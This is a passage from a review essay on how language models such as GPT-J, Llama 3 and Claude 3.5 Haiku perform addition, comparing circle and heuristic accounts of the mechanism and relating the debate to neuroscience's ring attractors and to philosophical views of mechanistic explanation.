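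Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a straight line would have to be extremely precise. A line fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers had an R² of 0.997, which leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two such numbers increases the error to about 2.2, so rounding to the nearest whole number usually gives the wrong answer. For answers below 100, addition along this line was less than 20 percent accurate, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

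The circles help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose each circle gives a possible answer c the score cos(2π(95 − c)/T), and the model adds up the scores with equal weight:

| Answer to 36 + 59 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Below 100, the strongest competing answer is ten away from the right one. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were ten too low and 27.9 percent were ten too high. The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model needs something else to tell them apart, perhaps the line.

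Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against another possible explanation, failure to carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports that interventions on a learned "carry" subspace did not support a simple causal account, though carry information may still be present.

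This pattern of errors doesn't favour the helix over the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model combines the correct last digit with an estimate of the sum that is off by more than five, its answer will also be wrong by ten.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from the neurons and reached a very different conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reported mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers from 0 to 1,000. To find the parts of the model responsible for arithmetic, they used only problems it answered correctly.

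Activation patching identified a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When the components outside this circuit were set to their average values, the circuit kept 96 percent of the correct answer's normalised logit. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Some neurons respond when the first number is even, others when the result falls within a range. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but doesn't determine the answer. Many such rules, or heuristics, can together single out the right answer by each adding a little to its score. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

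Ablation supports these labels. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

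Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models rely on an unordered "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They plausibly attribute errors to relevant neurons that add too little to the correct answer's score, and to neurons that fail to respond to problems their rule should cover. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

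The experiments show that the individual rules matter, but not that the rules are unordered. Ten neurons, one for each last digit, would look like ten heuristics when plotted separately, even if their output weights pointed to ten evenly spaced positions on a circle. Detecting such a circle requires studying the neurons' combined output, but Nikankin and colleagues mostly compared each neuron's output with the tokens it makes more likely. They regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism.

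### One module for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines both the neurons and the circles in Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked "What is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. One would have expected it to rotate the circles in which language models arrange months and weekdays instead.

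They located the addition by searching for small subspaces where copying the contents from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying either the starting month or the number of months succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could now copy the answer. Months or weekdays formed a circle at the word naming the starting month or day, but at the last token, where the model adds, they could not reliably recover such a circle until layers 22 to 25.

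Searching for a subspace by its effect on the output can find dormant pathways, so copying between tasks is a stronger test. Although Feucht and colleagues fitted the subspaces separately for each task, copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into a plain sum produced either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 higher in more than 60 percent of cases.

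The extra 100 makes sense if the copied information consists of circles. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The period of 20 may also help explain why Llama is more accurate than GPT-J, because two answers ten apart lie on opposite sides of that circle.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer-18 MLP, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86 percent, with most of the errors on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

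The 28 neurons form groups by period, and each group writes to the plane of the circle with the same period. In one neuron of period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other factor responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron multiplies the two, so it responds mainly when both conditions hold. Each neuron's output is an arrow in the plane, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points at the angle of the sum.

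This study comes closer to passing the weights test than the helix study does, because it identifies the weights that write to the circles. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that write to the subspace of the sum, which guarantees some alignment but not the grouping by period that they found. The steering evidence is weaker, because they had to make the circles ten times their usual size to change the answer by moving the sum around them. This suggests that later layers also rely on something besides the circles.

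Given this result, the circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent the day before and after the calculation without taking part in the addition. Engels and colleagues could change a model's answer by swapping the starting day, but this would work whether the model rotated the circle or converted the day into a number. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama at layer 28, after the circle had reappeared, so their experiment doesn't show that the addition uses the circle either. Mistral 7B might work differently.

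Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how the model converts 14 into February. That step often fails. On month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the sum into a plain addition problem still gave the correct number 63 percent of the time.

### How far the accounts conflict

The four studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank them.

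| Study | Main model | Numbers | Share explained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | Helix has 86% of the effect of the full activation | How two helices become one |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0 to 1,000 | Circuit keeps 96% of the normalised logit | Whether the rules are organised |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | No overall figure | How the model recognises that it should add |
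| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 100, plus months, weekdays and hours | 28 neurons keep accuracy at 86%, down from 95%, when the rest of their MLP is off | How a sum becomes a month |

The helix and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Much of it comes from differences in terminology and in what each team examined. Researchers who plot a neuron that responds to every fifth number on its own would call it a heuristic, while those who follow its output would call it part of a circle. Among studies published in 2026, the one by Feucht and colleagues comes closest to testing the accounts against each other. It supports both descriptions of the same neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but it didn't compare how well the accounts predict the model's errors.

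Neurons that respond to a range of results are harder to describe with circles. A neuron built only from circles whose periods divide 100 could not single out results from 150 to 180, because it would respond equally to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Plotting the responses of these range neurons from 0 to 1,000 would show whether they repeat every 100. If they don't, the model must also represent size in some other way, as the line in the helix and the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

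Reuse across tasks doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. All but one of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for months, weekdays and hours were also among the 28 for plain addition, which is consistent with a general algorithm. But table entries can be reused too. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its lookup feature for 6 + 9 for journal citations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were specific to that operation, which is compatible with a single addition module shared across tasks.

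Researchers still disagree about how systematic the rules are. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit would justify trusting Llama 3.1 8B on unseen examples, insofar as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. The second condition matters because, on the month questions, the model can add correctly and still name the wrong month.

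Testing a model on longer numbers can help show whether it has learned a true algorithm, which should extend to them, or a collection of rules, which might not. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training made remainders, such as the last digit of a sum, easier to read from a model's activations, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. This is good evidence that representing numbers on circles doesn't guarantee a general procedure. The cause of the failure is less clear, because a model could represent longer numbers poorly or add them incorrectly. In GPT-J, the representation changes abruptly at 100, so an error above 100 could come from the representation rather than the addition.

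A cleaner test would train a model on sums that never pair a final 6 with a final 9, although both endings appear in other sums. A model that had learned to add angles should still get 36 + 59 right, while one that relied on a table would have no entry for 6 + 9 and might get only the approximate size of the answer right. The outcome may depend on how the model was trained. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on addition develop periodic representations with some tokenizers but not others. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation that emerges depends partly on the training algorithm and chance.

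## The same dispute in neuroscience and the philosophy of science

Neuroscientists had a similar disagreement long before the one over addition, in which one team catalogued neurons and another fitted a helix to whole activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the neuroscience dispute to experiments on neurons that respond to one kind of thing, such as a tilted bar or a face. Some researchers thought these cells explained how the brain recognises objects. Others studied the information that many cells carry together, and later how the activity of a whole population changes over time.

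Place cells show what single cells can and can't explain. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Different cells fire in different places, and together they cover a room much as ten dictionary features cover the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, point out that a place cell's activity varies a lot between repeated trials. Recordings from many cells suggest that it varies because the population's activity takes a different path across a manifold each time. In some decision tasks, this manifold encodes both the animal's location and the evidence it has gathered so far, so labeling a cell with only a place would leave out the evidence.

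### Sherrington and Hopfield

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between nerve cells, and John Hopfield, who showed how a network can store memories in its collective activity. On the Sherringtonian view, explaining a mental ability means identifying the neurons involved, what each does with its inputs, and where it sends the result. On the Hopfieldian view, it means describing a space of possible activity patterns and how the brain's activity moves through that space.

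Both sides accept that neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which comes first in an explanation. Barack and Krakauer compare this to explaining why a ball broke a window. The ball's speed explains the break, and the throw explains the speed. For a Hopfieldian, the wiring between neurons is like the throw. It explains the population's activity, which explains the behaviour.

Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view, partly because of problems like XOR. If a and b are each 0 or 1, no straight line separates the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no weighted sum of a and b can detect XOR. With a third coordinate, ab, the sum

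a + b − 2ab

is 1 in the right cases and 0 in the others. Neurons that respond to combinations of inputs supply extra coordinates of this kind. In a memory task, the activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions on trials where the animals made mistakes, and the difference disappeared when the analysis left out responses to combinations. Barack and Krakauer take the number of dimensions, a property of the population, to help explain the mistakes.

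They concede that a single neuron could in principle compute XOR by adding one input, subtracting the other, and responding to the size of the result whatever its sign. But they object that each such problem would need its own dedicated circuit, which would soon become impractical. This argument is weaker than one from impossibility, and the narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B suggest that a large network has room for quite a lot of dedicated parts.

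The argument continued at a 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. Speakers included Barack, Krakauer and Tatiana Engel, who is among the researchers who want to join the two views.

### Computation as movement through a space

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, set out the case for studying populations. They treat a population of neurons as a dynamical system, whose present state and inputs determine how it changes next. If x lists the neurons' firing rates and u lists the inputs, then

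dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

where f depends on the connections between the neurons and the processes inside them.

A pendulum is a simple system of this type. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and without friction, in suitable units,

dp/dt = v

dv/dt = −sin p

As a pendulum swings, a plot of its velocity against its position traces a closed loop. Its position alone doesn't show which way it is moving, but its position and velocity together, called its state, determine its later motion until someone pushes it. A push is an input, and it generally moves the state onto a different loop. Vyas and colleagues propose that a population of neurons computes in a similar way, with its starting state and inputs determining the path of activity that produces a movement or a decision.

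This claim is stronger than the claim that activity lies on a manifold, because it concerns the rule, f, that determines how the activity changes. But nobody knows f for a real brain circuit. Vyas and colleagues therefore train an artificial recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity or perform the same task, and study that. They approximate the network with simpler linear systems, often around fixed points, where the state stops changing. A linear system can do only a few things, such as decay, grow or oscillate, so researchers can work out its behaviour exactly. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* adds that this kind of analysis can work even when researchers can't interpret individual neurons.

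Langdon and colleagues warn that two artificial networks trained on the same task can produce similar low-dimensional activity through different connections, so a close match between a trained network's activity and a brain's is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's sense of direction is the best example of researchers combining the two descriptions. E-PG neurons form a circle in the fly's brain. At any moment only a small group of neighbouring cells is active, and this bump of activity moves round the circle as the fly turns. To read the heading, researchers divide the circle into wedges of 22.5 degrees, draw an arrow towards each wedge with a length equal to the wedge's activity, and add the arrows. If two neighbouring wedges centred at 0 and 22.5 degrees are equally active and the rest are silent, the sum points to 11.25 degrees.

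Theorists proposed a circuit that could do this, called a ring attractor, more than 20 years before researchers confirmed the wiring.

1. Cells with similar preferred headings excite each other, which keeps the bump going without outside input.
2. All the cells inhibit each other equally, which prevents a second bump.
3. Two further groups of cells move the bump. Each takes input from the heading cells at one position and excites those at the next, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Turning the body activates one group more than the other.

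The strength of a connection between two heading cells depends only on the angle between their preferred headings. The table of weekday similarities has the same symmetry, since the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the weekly cycle.

Langdon and colleagues describe how experiments confirmed this design. Researchers used electron microscopy to reconstruct the connections and identify the cells that move the bump, called P-EN neurons. P-EN neurons on the left and right sides of the brain push the bump in opposite directions. When researchers created an artificial bump with light, the existing one disappeared, as the model predicts. The anatomy has more cell types than the model, which theorists have since refined.

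The fly therefore provides the kind of evidence that the weights test requires. The P-EN neurons shift the bump by about the same amount wherever it is, much as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate one counting curve relative to another. The experiment with light is less like a steering test, because it measured how the ring responded rather than where the fly went next.

Finding the ring alone would not have identified this circuit, because another model produces the same ring through inhibition between the heading cells and the cells that move the bump, without any excitation among the heading cells.

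### Rings and tori without a known circuit

Langdon and colleagues compare the fly with systems where researchers know less about the connections.

| System | Shape in the activity | Connections that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, heading | Ring | Mapped cell by cell, and match the model |
| Mouse, heading | Ring | Unknown |
| Rat, position | Torus | Unknown |
| Monkey, remembered location | Circle | Unknown |
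| Artificial network, decisions that depend on context | A few interacting patterns | Inferred from activity, then confirmed by changing activity and weights |

The rat's torus comes from grid cells, each of which fires when the rat is at a corner of a triangular lattice covering the floor. If the rat moves by one lattice spacing in either of two directions, the cells return to the same joint pattern of activity, so the possible patterns form a torus. The torus stays almost the same in different rooms and during sleep, which is good evidence that it comes from the brain's connections rather than from what the rat sees, but doesn't show which connections are responsible.

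Shapes can still lead researchers to a circuit. In young zebrafish, researchers had to hold the head still to record from the brain, so they couldn't measure which heading each cell preferred. They found the heading circuit anyway, because the activity of its cells formed a ring. In the line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found features first and used them to work out which curves to look for. So neither description is generally better for discovery.

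### Circuits made of patterns

The fly's neurons are unusually easy to label. In the prefrontal cortex, most neurons respond to mixtures of several task variables, and only 5 to 10 percent are steadily active while an animal holds something in memory. A diagram that gave each neuron a single label would not describe this area well.

Langdon and colleagues suggest that the parts of a circuit can instead be patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Take four neurons and the two patterns

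q₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and q₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½)

and suppose that the table of connections is J = q₂q₁ᵀ, so the connection from neuron j to neuron i is entry i of q₂ times entry j of q₁. Then Jq₁ = q₂, which means that activity in the first pattern drives the second. But all 16 connections have strength ¼ or −¼, and no single one reveals what the circuit does. Larger circuits are sums of such terms, one for each pair of patterns that interact. Parameter decomposition splits a language model's weights into pieces of the same form.

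This matters for the choice between features and manifolds because it shows that a circuit's parts can be directions or planes instead of single neurons, as long as specific weights read from them and write to them.

Langdon and Engel tested the idea on artificial networks trained to make context-dependent decisions. They fitted a small circuit to each network's activity and compared the result with that of a standard method, which looks for a separate direction for each task variable. The two methods contradicted each other on how the networks represent irrelevant stimuli. When the researchers changed the networks' activity and connections in specific patterns, the results supported only the small circuit. Two geometric descriptions of the same activity can therefore conflict, and interventions can show which is right. However, Langdon and Engel developed the small-circuit method themselves,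 and nobody yet knows whether brains have circuits of this form.

### When a description explains

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains how a system works only if its variables correspond to parts of the system and the relations between the variables correspond to causal interactions between those parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work to separate mechanistic models from merely descriptive ones. One advantage of a mechanistic model is that it shows how to change the outcome. A wave fitted to a pendulum's recorded positions predicts where the pendulum will be next, but it can't predict what happens if someone shortens the string. An equation that includes gravity and the length of the string can predict the effect of that change.

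Others reply that a mathematical description can explain without such a detailed map. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* gives Hopfield's model of memory as an example of an abstract model that loses low-level predictions but explains precisely how a system works. In the simplest version, a network of units that are each 1 or −1 stores one pattern p by setting the connection between units i and j to pᵢpⱼ. If the current state is s, the total input to unit i is

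pᵢ(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …)

and the unit takes the sign of this input. Suppose there are 100 units and 30 of them are wrong. The sum in brackets is then 70 − 30 = 40, which is positive, so every unit switches to its correct value. This explains why part of a memory can bring back the whole, and the explanation would hold for many networks that differ in their details.

A supporter of Kaplan and Craver could answer that Hopfield's model does have a coarse map, from its units to neurons and from its connections to synapses. The disagreement is then partly about how coarse a map is acceptable. Williams and colleagues note that other critics want explanations based on causes and interventions but not necessarily on mechanisms, and that much depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism".

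The broad definition seems more sensible for neural networks. If researchers can identify the weights that rotate a circle, they can reasonably say they have found a mechanism, even though the circle is spread over hundreds of neurons. But even under the broad definition, finding a circle doesn't establish a mechanism if nobody has identified an operation on it.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed understanding a neural system at three levels: the task it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. In the experiments with small networks, modular addition is the task, the Clock and the Pizza are two possible algorithms, and the neurons and weights are the implementation.

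Goodfire cites Marr in support of explaining networks at several levels, but its levels of representation, computation and behaviour don't match his. Marr's algorithmic level covers both representations and the operations on them, so it would include the geometric structures that Goodfire compares to data structures. The weights would belong to Marr's implementation level, but Goodfire's list has no separate level for them.

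Marr's levels give geometric accounts a reasonable defence against the objection that they leave out neurons, because an account of an algorithm is supposed to leave out most of the implementation. But such an account is also a claim about which algorithm the system uses, and that claim can be false. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are different algorithms that use the same circles.

### Is geometry merely descriptive?

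Langdon and colleagues say that a manifold without a link to its circuit is "merely an abstract statistical description". This is a fair judgement of the weekday circle in GPT-2, which nobody has connected to any successful calculation. But the counting curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku are part of a mechanism, because the boundary heads act on them.

Williams and colleagues think that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They think different divisions can suit different purposes, and they reject the search for one true division. This fits the view that features and manifolds are sometimes dual descriptions, but it doesn't make every description acceptable. If Llama 3.1 8B adds months without using the circle of months, as the results of Feucht and colleagues suggest, then the circle isn't part of the addition,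 whatever the researcher's purpose.

Philosophers also distinguish a representation's content, what it is about, from its vehicle, the thing inside the system that carries the content. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean either. Someone who describes seven weekday directions and someone who describes a circle can agree that the content is the day of the week and disagree only about the vehicle. On this account, a vehicle's function is to carry information that guides the system's behaviour. If no later layer uses a circle, then the circle contains information about the day but doesn't represent the day in this sense.

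Hu and colleagues apply a similar standard to every proposed unit of explanation, including neurons, features, circuits and shapes. They treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, and they separate three questions that researchers often confuse: whether a system contains some information, whether it uses that information, and what role the part containing it plays. Studies of human vision illustrate the difference between the first two. Researchers can read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object.

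An intervention can show that a part matters without revealing its role. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's output. Backup heads in GPT-2 Small cause the opposite problem by hiding the effect of removing the name movers.

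A study of mice by Hu and colleagues shows what combining interventions can reveal. Before a planned movement, both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its predictive activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. They conclude that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Most steering experiments on language models change one subspace at one layer, so they can't reveal this kind of organisation.

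### Weights that researchers can read and change

The comparison with the brain is misleading in one respect, because researchers have much more access to artificial networks. Neuroscientists can rarely measure both the activity and the connections of the same neurons, and Langdon and colleagues say that changing connections in a chosen pattern is not yet possible in animals. Anyone with an artificial network's weights can read and change every one of them, record every activation, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. Interpretability researchers therefore have the exact function they are studying, whereas neuroscientists have to approximate the unknown function f with a trained network.

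Access to the weights doesn't make them easy to understand. Researchers have trained recurrent networks to keep track of their position in a simulated space, and the connections of any one unit looked random. The researchers found the local excitation and wider inhibition of the attractor models only after they arranged the units by preferred position and averaged over many of them. They knew how to arrange the units because theorists had already described such circuits. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language model does. In the fly, the shape was also easy to see because the heading cells physically form a ring.

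Still, a missing link between a shape and a mechanism is a weaker reason for doubt in neuroscience than in interpretability. Neuroscientists don't know the wiring behind a mouse's heading ring mostly because of limits on what they can measure, so this gap is hardly evidence against the ring. In an open language model, researchers can search for the weights that use a shape, and they should report whether they tried. Kantamneni and Tegmark had every weight of GPT-J but could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. Their failure is a modest reason to doubt that GPT-J adds by rotation, though the calculation may be spread over too many neurons for their method to find.
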